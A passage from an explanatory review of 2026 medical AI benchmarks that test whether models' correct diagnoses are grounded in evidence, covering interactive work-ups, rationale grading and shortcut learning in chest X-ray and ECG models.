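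3. Point to it, by choosing the right leads (the views recorded by the electrodes), the right stretch of the recording or the right range for a measurement.
4. Decide whether the evidence so far confirms the diagnosis, rules it out or is insufficient.

The table shows results for four models on the samples from PTB-XL, one of the benchmark's two sources. The strict measure counts a chain as complete only if every step is right. The lenient measure does not penalize a model for reaching a verdict too early. Depth is the average number of steps, out of four, that a model completes for each finding.

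| Model | First diagnosis correct | Complete chain, strict | Complete chain, lenient | Depth | Diagnosis correct when given the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1-RL | 85.9% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 1.79 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 1.99 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 11.3% | 2.08 | 92.0% |
| Hulu-Med 32B | 57.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1.62 | 99.3% |

No model completed more than about 7% of the chains on the strict measure or 11% on the lenient one. Most models could choose the right criterion but then failed to detect the finding or show where it was. The last column supports this reading. Hulu-Med did little better than chance on the first yes-or-no question but was almost always right once the prompt contained the correct findings, which suggests that it could apply the medical rules but couldn't read the recording.

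ECG-R1-RL, a model trained specifically on ECGs, is the exception in that column. It often answered that it needed further findings even when it had them all. When Oh and colleagues removed that option, it was right about 90% of the time, so its 22.6% mostly reflects trouble with the answer format.

Requiring a complete chain is a very strict test of whether evidence supports a diagnosis. By this test, at least 92% of ECG-R1-RL's correct first diagnoses are ungrounded. But a case has about ten follow-up questions, and a model that answers each one correctly 80% of the time, independently, will complete only 11% of the chains. Placing a QRS duration of 135 milliseconds in the 120–130 range breaks the chain, although both values are abnormally long. Oh and colleagues also note that experienced doctors often confirm a diagnosis from one very clear finding without checking the rest. The depth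 score and the effect of supplying the findings are therefore better guides to what the models can't do.

### What the rationale leaves out

A rationale can leave out an essential check even if every statement in it is correct. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray without considering a blood clot in the lungs. A grader who marks only what the model wrote will find nothing wrong.

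*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) addresses this with a profile for each disease. The profile lists the disease's typical presentation, the findings for and against it, other diseases that resemble it, the critical tests, any missing information to look for, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. A model that proposes a disease must cover the items in that disease's profile. For pulmonary embolism, these include imaging evidence, an assessment of risk severity, and other causes of breathlessness. For interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs, the model should consider autoimmune disease, infection, and the patient's exposures.

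The checking software marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has done a CT scan, for example, it marks the imaging requirement for embolism as unresolved rather than treating the missing scan as normal. A yes-or-no scheme couldn't distinguish an incomplete rationale, which calls for more information, from a contradicted one, which calls for a different diagnosis.

Language models extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease, and physicians reviewed them. Cao and Chen tested the method on 188 difficult cases, with the evidence presented in three stages. GPT-5.5 revised its answers with the checks on, and its score for diagnostic precision rose from 0.60 to 0.71. Its score for grounding its explanation in the evidence rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. These are averages, so they don't show how many correct diagnoses had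 an unmet obligation.

Language models also did the checking and the scoring, and Cao and Chen warn that an early misreading can carry through to later steps. They report no comparison of the model's grades with clinicians' grades. *EvidenceRL* compares its entailment model only with another entailment model. The sensitivity and specificity required for the correction for grader error are therefore unknown for these methods.

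Model graders have a mixed record on other tasks. Experts mostly agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements in *MedQA-MM*, but the grader of the Polish open questions was more lenient than the experts and often missed errors outside the part of an answer that matched the reference. Such a grader would probably also miss flaws in the rationales of correct answers, since those answers always contain the right diagnosis.

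### From the rationale to the cause of the answer

Even a perfect grader could assess only what the model wrote. A model could choose lung cancer because the exam often pairs smokers with cancer, then explain the choice with an accurate account of clubbing, and the rationale would pass every check above. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that their rubric grades "expressed clinical reasoning" and that a score is not direct evidence of the process inside the model. They also cite experiments in which models often mispredicted how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, a reason to doubt what models report about themselves.

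One of the comparison methods in *EvidenceRL* improved models' rationales much more than their diagnoses. It trained models on pairs of responses, always preferring the one whose reasoning the record supported better, regardless of whether the diagnosis was right. For Gemma-3-4B, the share of correct predictions with grounded reasoning rose from 66.0% to 86.4%, while the share of predictions that were correct rose only from about 53% to 55%. Grading the rationales can't show whether the model learned to rely more on the record while reaching much the same diagnoses, or only learned to write better explanations for diagnoses it would have given anyway.

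A model can give mostly sound reasons on one part of an exam and get no measurable benefit from the images on another. On the Spanish exam, Gemma-3-27B gave the fewest wrong reasons of the four models. On a different set of 171 exam questions with images, it scored 67.8% with the right image, 69.6% with none and 67.3% with an image from another question. The images changed some of its answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

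A flawed rationale also doesn't prove that the answer was ungrounded. The Spanish study counts mistakes in rejecting the wrong options, but a model can be wrong about pulmonary fibrosis and still have chosen lung cancer because of the smoking and the new clubbing. GPT-4V's confusion over the two views of a syphilis lesion is a similar case. A model trained on thousands of ECGs might recognise the overall shape of a bundle branch block without being able to point to the right segment, or it might have learned a shortcut from those ECGs. An evaluator has to withhold or swap the recording to find out whether the model uses it at all.

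A flawed rationale is a problem in itself if a doctor or student will read it. For measuring grounding, though, rationales are most useful for choosing what to test next. The hallucinated visual reasoning rate already combines rationales with random image swaps. A more precise test would change the finding that the rationale relies on. If a model's rationale for answering lung cancer is that the clubbing was new, the evaluator could rewrite the case to make the clubbing many years old, and adjust the other details until a clinician agrees that pulmonary fibrosis is the best answer. If the model still answers lung cancer, the stated reason probably had little effect on its answer. If it switches to fibrosis, the evaluator can restore the other details one at a time to check that the timing of the clubbing caused the switch.

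## Grading the evidence a model gathers before it diagnoses

A model writes a rationale once it has an answer. In an interactive work-up, where the model has to request each piece of evidence and decide when to stop, a log also records the evidence it had when it answered.

Such a log can settle some cases. For example, a model that diagnoses pneumonia without requesting the chest X-ray can't have read it. But someone still has to decide which evidence the diagnosis needed, and benchmarks published in 2026 do this in quite different ways.

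### Ordering scans one at a time

The cases in *DDx-TRACE* (2026) come from EuroRad, a public collection of radiology teaching cases, and all involve neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. Physicians labelled each imaging exam in a case as essential, optional or unnecessary. The researchers then tested 13 models on 191 cases, which typically contain four exams each. A case runs as follows:

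1. The model reads the patient's history. It learns how many exams are available, but not which ones.
2. It requests one exam in its own words. If the request matches an exam in the case, the model receives the images without any expert description. If not, it receives nothing, and the request still counts.
3. At every turn, it lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1.
4. After at most six requests, it gives its final list and says where the abnormality is.

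A model grader scores the top diagnosis from 0 to 3 and divides by three. A result of 2/3 or more counts as sufficiently correct. In one case, the correct answer is bilateral medial medullary infarction, a stroke affecting both sides of the lower brainstem. "Medial medullary infarction" scores 2 out of 3 and passes, while "brainstem infarct" scores 1 and fails.

A model reaches a supported diagnosis if, at any of its eight allowed turns, its top diagnosis passes and it has obtained every essential exam, so the support threshold is 100%. The table shows six of the models.

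| Model | Average diagnosis score | Essential exams obtained | Supported diagnosis reached | Exams requested per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 77% | 30.9% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 | 72% | 25.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 71% | 16.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 72% | 15.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.35 | 43% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.17 | 58% | 2.6% | 4.7 |

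The best rate, 30.9%, is a share of all cases, so it doesn't mean that 69.1% of correct diagnoses lacked support. The benchmark's timing figures allow a rough estimate of the share of correct diagnoses that did. They give the average turn at which a passing diagnosis first topped the model's list, counting cases where this never happened as 9. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4.429. The earliest possible turn is 1, so each success lowers a case's figure by at most 8. The model must therefore have had a passing diagnosis at the top of its list at some point in at least (9 − 4.429)/8 = 57% of cases.

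Gemini 3 Flash combined a correct diagnosis at some turn with all the essential exams in only 30.9% of cases. So in at least 45% of the cases where it had the right diagnosis at some turn, it never had full support for it. The same calculation gives at least 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for GPT-5.4 Mini. These figures include diagnoses the model later abandoned, and missing one essential exam is enough for a diagnosis to count as not fully supported.

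Gemini 3 Flash also graded the diagnoses, including its own. On a sample of outputs, its pass-or-fail judgements agreed with a human reference about 74% of the time and with GPT-5.4's 94% of the time. The two model graders may share some mistakes. A fixed program matches requests to exams, so the count of essential exams doesn't depend on either model's grading.

### A correct answer with missing scans

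In one case, the patient has caudal regression syndrome, a birth defect in which the lower end of the spine doesn't form fully. GPT-5.4 Mini named the syndrome and got the full diagnosis score of 1, above the 2/3 threshold. But it made one invalid request and never obtained the relevant MRI scans, so its essential evidence was incomplete and it didn't reach a supported diagnosis.

The log rules out the possibility that the model recognised the syndrome on the MRI, but it doesn't show what the model used instead. The model may have inferred the answer from the history, or it may have remembered the case, since EuroRad is public.

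The MRI may also have been essential for the patient's care but not for naming the disease. Missing vertebrae can be visible on a plain X-ray, while doctors need an MRI to check the spinal cord before they plan treatment. So when a model skips a test that is essential to the work-up, its diagnosis isn't always a guess.

### Auditing hospital records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses real hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified patients at one academic medical centre. The systems investigate questions about past admissions, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, rather than diagnosing new patients. They search the record with a set of tools and can look up the relevant guidelines. The benchmark applies each of 25 questions to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases.

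The system must return one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the evidence is medically ambiguous. For the kidney question, "yes" requires a sufficient rise in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. If the record shows no rise but has only one reading in the 48 hours, the right verdict is indeterminate for lack of data, because the doctors may have missed the peak. If the patient was on chronic dialysis, the usual thresholds don't apply and the case is medically ambiguous.

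Clinicians also wrote a list of process criteria for each question. Some are required actions, and others are prohibited shortcuts, such as relying on a billing code alone or treating the time when a doctor ordered a scan as the time when it took place. A model grader compares the system's report with its log, so a system gets no credit for claiming a check that it didn't do. Each criterion has a weight, and

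process score = (weight of required actions done − weight of shortcuts taken) / weight of all required actions

with zero as the minimum. Defect-free accuracy is simpler. It is the share of runs in which the verdict is correct and the system took no prohibited shortcut.

Accuracy for the 16 systems ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower. The table's last column divides this drop by accuracy, which gives the luck rate if an "unsupported" answer is defined as one where the system took a prohibited shortcut.

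| System | Accuracy (rank) | Defect-free accuracy (rank) | Correct verdicts with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% (1) | 71.3% (1) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% (2) | 70.0% (2) | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% (3) | 65.6% (joint 4) | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% (5) | 67.5% (3) | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% (7) | 57.9% (12) | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% (12) | 60.8% (7) | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places in the rankings, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because they are only about 5 cases apart on accuracy and about 14 on defect-free accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls much further, from nearly 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on accuracy to about 3 points behind on defect-free accuracy.

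GPT-5.5's first place needs some caution because GPT-5.5 was also the grader. It was also one of the three models, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose majority vote set the reference verdicts. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with the reference verdict in 64 of 70 cases, but they worked from the three models' reports rather than searching the records themselves.

### A test that nobody did

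These scores can differ greatly for the same run, as one case shows. A patient with cirrhosis was admitted to hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver failure, and a moderate amount of fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid, called spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, can trigger the confusion. Doctors check for it by drawing off some of the fluid with a needle. The record contains no sign that anyone did this, so the infection can be neither confirmed nor ruled out, and the reference verdict is "lack of data".

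Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. The scenario has five required actions and four prohibited shortcuts.

| Verdict | Systems | Took a prohibited shortcut | Required actions done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | Yes | 1 to 3 |
| Yes | 5 | No | 2 or 3 |
| No (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1 | No | 3 |
| Lack of data (correct) | 3 | No | 0 |

All seven systems in the first row took the same shortcut, stating that peritonitis had been excluded even though there was no fluid result. Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that a likely cause had gone unchecked, which is one of the required actions, but it still answered no.

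The three systems that reached the correct verdict, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, did none of the required actions, and their process scores are zero. They also took no prohibited shortcut, so they get full credit under the definition of defect-free accuracy. A system that answered "lack of data" without opening the record could get the same scores.

Defect-free accuracy is therefore an upper limit on grounded accuracy. It excludes correct diagnoses that the model reached in a way clinicians had thought to prohibit, but it doesn't require supporting evidence for the rest. An evaluator could estimate grounded accuracy more closely by also requiring the one or two most important actions, such as the fluid test.

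All 16 systems gave a definite verdict in 21% to 55% of cases where the record couldn't support one, but called a case indeterminate in only 7% to 17% of cases where the record could settle it. Lucky "lack of data" verdicts are therefore probably not the main problem on this benchmark.

### Naming the evidence at the end

Another approach lets the model choose its own evidence and then checks it against the log. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built 468 text cases from exam questions, hospital data and published case reports. The model starts with something like "male, 45, chest pain for 3 hours". A second language model plays the patient and releases parts of the record on request, but releases nothing if asked for everything at once. The diagnosing model can ask for one thing per turn, such as the past history,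 a physical examination or a named test, for up to ten turns.

The model then gives a diagnosis and three findings that support it. A grader, DeepSeek-v3, scores the diagnosis and the findings separately, each from 0 to 2. This leads to two measures:

strict evidence quality = share of cases where all three findings are in the log and clearly support the diagnosis

fully supported accuracy = share of cases where this is true and the diagnosis is exactly right

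Suppose the model diagnoses a heart attack in the man with chest pain and cites an ECG it never ordered. Even if the diagnosis is right, the case fails on evidence because the model made up one of the findings. Fully supported accuracy is a form of grounded accuracy that uses the log and the three findings to test support.

Zhan and colleagues chart fully supported accuracy for each of their 15 models. It can't exceed the lower of accuracy and strict evidence quality, so the last column of this table gives its upper limit.

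| Model | Accuracy, full case | Accuracy, interactive | Strict evidence quality, interactive | Fully supported accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% | 49.4% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 59.2% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7% | 45.1% | 52.1% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 16.2% |

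Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correct diagnosis without full support in at least 6.9% of all cases, or about one in seven of its correct diagnoses. The paper gives this figure as "approximately 7%", but it is a minimum because some of the cases with good evidence had a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. At least 30% of the small distilled DeepSeek model's correct diagnoses lacked full support.

Only the joint measure shows how often a correct diagnosis and good evidence occur in the same case. Zhan and colleagues see it as a good sign when evidence quality is higher than accuracy, as it is for Qwen3-32B, but those two averages don't establish that the model's correct diagnoses had good evidence.

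On average across the models, accuracy fell by 12.75 points from the full case to the interactive version, and evidence quality fell by 24.36 points. Part of the larger drop comes from the rules, because a model given the full case can cite any finding in the record, while in the interactive version it can cite only what it asked for. A model that names the right disease after two questions may not have three good findings to cite.

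### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

A model may also ask sensible questions but stop too soon. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to stop in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* by taking away the model's choice of what to ask. Their benchmark, MedEVM, has 1,050 cases based on published case reports. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives one piece of evidence per turn in a fixed order. After each piece, it either waits for the next or gives its answer, which ends the case.

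For each case, the researchers marked the earliest point at which the evidence rules out all nine wrong diagnoses. Suppose that point is the 21st of 25 pieces of evidence. A correct answer at piece 6 is premature, one at piece 21 is on time, and one at piece 24 is late. A wrong answer at piece 22 is a diagnostic error but not a timing error. Grading timing separately from correctness identifies premature correct answers, which ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish from grounded ones.

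Three language models marked the point independently, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same piece of evidence. Graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurately annotated.

Seven of the nine models also ran in thinking mode, where they reason at length before each response. This made them answer much earlier. The table shows four of these seven, with accuracy calculated over the cases they answered.

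| Model | Answered early, normal → thinking | Accuracy, normal → thinking | Correct answers that were premature, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% → 94.9% | 70.2% → 37.8% | at least 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% | at least 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% | at least 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% → 99.6% | 55.4% → 17.3% | at least 97% |

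The last column is calculated from the other two. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode answered prematurely in 94.9% of cases, so at most 5.1% of cases can have a correct answer that was not premature. If it answered every case, 37.8% of its answers were correct, so at least 32.7% were both premature and correct, which is at least 86% of its correct answers.

Feng and colleagues then blocked answers before the marked point. A model that tried to answer early had to wait until that point, when it could choose freely again. Among the cases each model had originally answered early, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points. Far fewer answers changed from correct to wrong or to no answer. In those cases, the model didn't keep its correct diagnosis when it received more evidence, as one would expect from a lucky guess.

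### Early recognition and other valid routes

An experienced dermatologist may recognise dermatomyositis as soon as the patient walks in, through skill rather than luck. Doctors also investigate the same complaint in different ways. A benchmark that rewards one complete work-up could therefore penalise good judgement.

The dermatologist who recognises the disease early is still relying on evidence, the rash, but an evaluator may also require muscle enzyme tests and a biopsy. *DDx-TRACE* partly addresses this problem by not penalising a diagnosis just for being early. A model can name the disease from the history at the first turn and still reach a supported diagnosis if it then orders the essential scans and keeps or returns to its diagnosis. A doctor who recognises a brain tumour from the history would normally want a scan too.

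MedEVM is much stricter, since an early answer ends the case. Its marked point, which requires the evidence to rule out every alternative, comes on average at piece 21.3 of 25.6. Doctors often act on less evidence. If the first ten pieces make one disease 95% likely, a correct answer then is a reasonable inference, but the timing measure counts it as premature. The prompt contains instructions both to wait for evidence that identifies a single diagnosis and to answer once the model can exclude the others "with adequate confidence", which could easily come earlier.

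However, if a model answers early because it has recognised the disease as an expert would, most of its early answers should be right. In thinking mode, the seven models answered early in 94% to nearly 100% of cases and were right in only 11% to 38% of the cases they answered. Some early answers may have been sound, but recognition can't generally explain why these models answered early. The models running normally are harder to judge without separate accuracy figures for early and later answers.

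Having several valid work-ups for a case is a bigger problem for *DDx-TRACE*. Before senior physicians settled the disagreements, pairs of physicians gave an exam the same importance label 75.2% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.36. Most disagreements were over whether an exam was essential or optional, which decides whether a diagnosis counts as supported. Senior physicians had to rule on at least one label in 182 of the 211 cases in the original collection, so the 30.9% figure might have been noticeably different with other senior physicians.

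The benchmark allows some freedom. Models phrase their own requests, and the order of the scans doesn't affect whether a diagnosis counts as supported. A separate score for order accepts ties where physicians considered two scans interchangeable. But each case has only one list of essential exams, which can only include scans from the published report. If a model requests a reasonable scan that the original doctors didn't do, it receives nothing and uses up one of its six requests.

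*CliniCARE-Bench* allows alternative routes to a diagnosis, since its defect-free accuracy accepts any route that avoids the prohibited shortcuts. This credits unusual but sound investigations, but it also lets a model pass without investigating at all, as in the peritonitis case. Zhan and colleagues don't require specific tests either. They accept any three findings that come from the log and support the diagnosis, so a model that investigates like a doctor could pass after a few well-chosen questions. However, three supportive findings may not rule out an obvious alternative diagnosis, so the reliability of the grade depends heavily on whether the grader notices the gap.

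MedEVM gives every model the evidence in the same order, so models do not choose their own route to a diagnosis. But when Feng and colleagues shuffled the evidence that came before the marked point, between 29% and 53% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model. A sound work-up should usually lead to the same diagnosis whichever test comes first, so some of the correct answers apparently depended on the order of the evidence.

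Accepting several lists of evidence, as in the earlier pulmonary embolism example, would be fairer. Having neuroradiologists work through the *DDx-TRACE* cases under the same rules would also help. If they reached a supported diagnosis in 90% of cases, the models' low rates would be clear evidence of poor work-ups, but if they did so in only 40%, much of the shortfall would come from the list.

### Obtaining evidence and using it

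Even with a perfect list of essential exams, the log records only what a model received. MedGemma 27B requested more exams than any other model in *DDx-TRACE* and obtained 58% of the essential ones, but scans barely improved its diagnoses. In one comparison, its diagnosis score was 0.14 with only the patient's history and 0.16 with the scans.

Gemini 3 Flash did benefit from imaging, scoring 0.54 when it could order scans and 0.35 from the history alone. But it could have earned up to about two thirds of the higher score without any scans. Some of the diagnoses in the "supported" 30.9% may therefore have been available from the history, with the essential exams adding little. As with any test that withholds evidence, this doesn't show that the model ignored the scans when it had them.

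The researchers also ran a version in which each scan came with an expert's written findings. The average score of five models rose from 0.39 to 0.58, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.42 to 0.69. The models also ordered more of the essential exams, which accounts for some of the improvement. But giving the models all the exams in the physicians' preferred order had raised the average only to 0.44, so the main difficulty seems to be reading the images.

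Chatrath and colleagues separately measure the share of required record sources that a system searched and the share of required findings that its report addressed. Claude Opus 5 scored 85% on the first measure and 84% on the second, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 81% and 67%. The two lists contain different items, so the gap between a system's scores isn't an exact measure of unused evidence. But the results do show that systems with similar searches can differ a lot in what they report. A finding in the report may also have had no influence on the verdict, for the same reasons that a rationale may not.

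*DDx-TRACE* may help show whether a piece of evidence affected the diagnosis, because the model gives new probabilities at every turn. If the probability of a tumour jumps from 20% to 80% when the MRI arrives, the scan probably had an effect. But a jump alone is weak evidence. Feng and colleagues compared what models did after a repeated piece of evidence and after irrelevant text, neither of which adds information about the diagnosis. The responses differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, so some change would occur whatever the new item contained.

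An evaluator could combine the log with an evidence swap. When the model requests the MRI, the software would return either the patient's own scan or one from a similar patient with a different disease, keeping everything before the request identical. Repeating each version several times would show how much the model's probabilities vary by chance. If, in both versions, they shift by more than that towards the disease of the patient whose scan it received, the model is using something in the scan. If it names the same disease either way, the MRI added no support for its answer.

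## What ungrounded correct answers mean for patients

A model that would name the same disease whatever the MRI showed is still right whenever the patient has that disease. The next patient is at risk because whatever cue the model relied on instead may be missing or point to the wrong disease.

### How accuracy depends on the frequency of a cue

Suppose a system gets 95% of cases right when a certain cue is present and 55% when it is absent. If *c* is the share of cases with the cue, then

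accuracy = 95% × *c* + 55% × (1 − *c*)

The system scores 79% (57% + 22%) on a benchmark where 60% of cases have the cue. In a hospital where only 10% of patients have the cue, it is right 59% of the time (9.5% + 49.5%). The table compares this system with a second hypothetical system that is right 75% of the time with or without the cue.

| Share of cases with the cue | System that depends on the cue | Steady system |
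|---|---|---|
| 60% (benchmark) | 79% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% (hospital) | 59% | 75% |

The first system leads by 4 points on the benchmark and trails by 16 points in the hospital. Adding more benchmark cases with the same mix would only make the 79% estimate more precise.

Of 1,000 benchmark cases, 600 have the cue, and the first system gets 570 of those right. If those 600 cases are otherwise as hard as the rest, it would get only 330 of them right without the cue. So about 240 of its 790 correct answers, or 30%, depend on the cue. An evaluator could discover this by reporting accuracy separately for cases with and without the cue, but only after someone has noticed and labelled the cue.

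A genuine sign of disease can produce the same pattern. Dermatomyositis is easier to diagnose when the patient has the eyelid rash, so a system would do worse in a clinic where fewer patients have the rash. But the disease causes the rash, whereas a shortcut can appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the disease.

### Hospitals, chest drains and COVID-19

The best-known real examples come from older image classifiers, which give each disease a score instead of writing an answer. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained a classifier on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and kept those from the third system, in Indiana, for testing. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly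 chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the first two systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

A classifier could get much of the way to 0.931 just by telling the two hospitals apart. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays but only 20% of the others. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays at all, gets

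AUC = 0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this rule on their test set. They also trained a classifier to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two hospitals.

Within each hospital, the pneumonia classifier did much worse, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A doctor compares patients within one hospital, so the 0.931 from the test that mixed the two hospitals didn't describe the accuracy any doctor would see. The 0.815 in Indiana is higher than both single-hospital figures. The drop therefore looks more like the loss of an advantage that existed only in the mixed test than a failure on new patients.

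To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how many of the pneumonia patients came from each. A roughly tenfold difference in pneumonia rates raised the score on the mixed test set but not on the Indiana data. They could not rule out that other differences between the hospitals also contributed.

Signs of treatment can also become shortcuts. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewing a classifier's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in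 the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis. The classifier did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. An emergency department that screens new arrivals would see very few drains, so 0.77 is a better guide than 0.87 to how the classifier would do there.

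Untreated pneumothoraces may also be harder to see, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier relied on drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains, even among X-rays labelled as having no pneumothorax.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested COVID-19 detectors built by a method that several teams had used. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while all the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease. The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

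To test one suspected cue, the researchers swapped the small markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. A marker in the style of the positive images raised the classifier's estimated odds of COVID-19. Swapping the markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size.

Testing a classifier at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise a patient's sex in both of their datasets. If men made up more of the positive cases in both, a classifier could use sex to score well on either one.

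*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers designed to detect particular shortcuts and found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in one COVID-19 collection, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated.

### When "no" is usually right

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five small open vision-language models about seven findings on chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays for each finding showed it. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered no to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, so they were right about half the X-rays but missed all 432 that showed one. Lingshu-7B found 67% of those 432, and MedGemma-4B found 38%.

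The 432 correct negatives are ungrounded, because the two models would have answered no anyway. On a balanced test, these answers produce a score of 50%, which is easy to recognise as chance. But a model that never reports a disease appears more accurate when the disease is rarer. In SIIM-ACR, a second collection that Kale and Bajwa used, 22.2% of the X-rays show a pneumothorax, so always answering no on the whole collection would score 77.8%. On a ward where 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, it would score 98%.

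Prompt wording and faint signs do not explain the failure. Qwen never answered yes under any of four prompts. Both models also missed all 432 pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest, in a balanced sample from SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined each one. A version of Qwen about ten times the size found only 19 of the 432 in the first collection. Yet a simple classifier could detect pneumothorax from the failing models' internal activity, so at least some of the evidence reached the models without changing their answers.

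These are small or older models, but newer ones can have similar problems. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared recent models with experienced intensive-care doctors. The models' balanced accuracy on pneumothorax-related findings was 50%, while the doctors averaged 77% on good-quality X-rays and 99% on poor-quality ones. The doctors' higher score on poor-quality X-rays is probably noise, since there were very few positive cases.

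A model with a better summary score, such as AUC, doesn't necessarily miss fewer positive cases, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, not how often it reports a finding. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, GPT-5.4 had the best AUC but detected very few of the positive cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected most of them but raised many false alarms.

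### Patients with unusual anatomy

Patients with rare anatomy have little effect on a benchmark score because there are so few of them. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. They asked 25 models and three medical students simple questions, such as how many kidneys or fingers an image shows. The last column shows how often the answer for an image of rare anatomy was the one expected for typical anatomy.

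| | Accuracy, typical anatomy | Accuracy, rare anatomy | Typical answer given for rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model on typical anatomy but got only a quarter of the images of rare anatomy right. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models still answered in 96% of cases that there were two. A model that ignored every image and gave the textbook answer would score 100% on typical anatomy and zero on rare anatomy, so many of the correct answers about typical anatomy may be ungrounded. Lingshu found the most pneumothoraces in Kale and Bajwa's test but did worst on rare anatomy in this one.

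These errors would barely change the score on an ordinary benchmark. About 1 in 500 people has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at the bottom. If GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 43.9% for those people alone, its overall score would drop by 0.07 percentage points. But the error could matter a great deal to a surgeon planning to operate on one of them.

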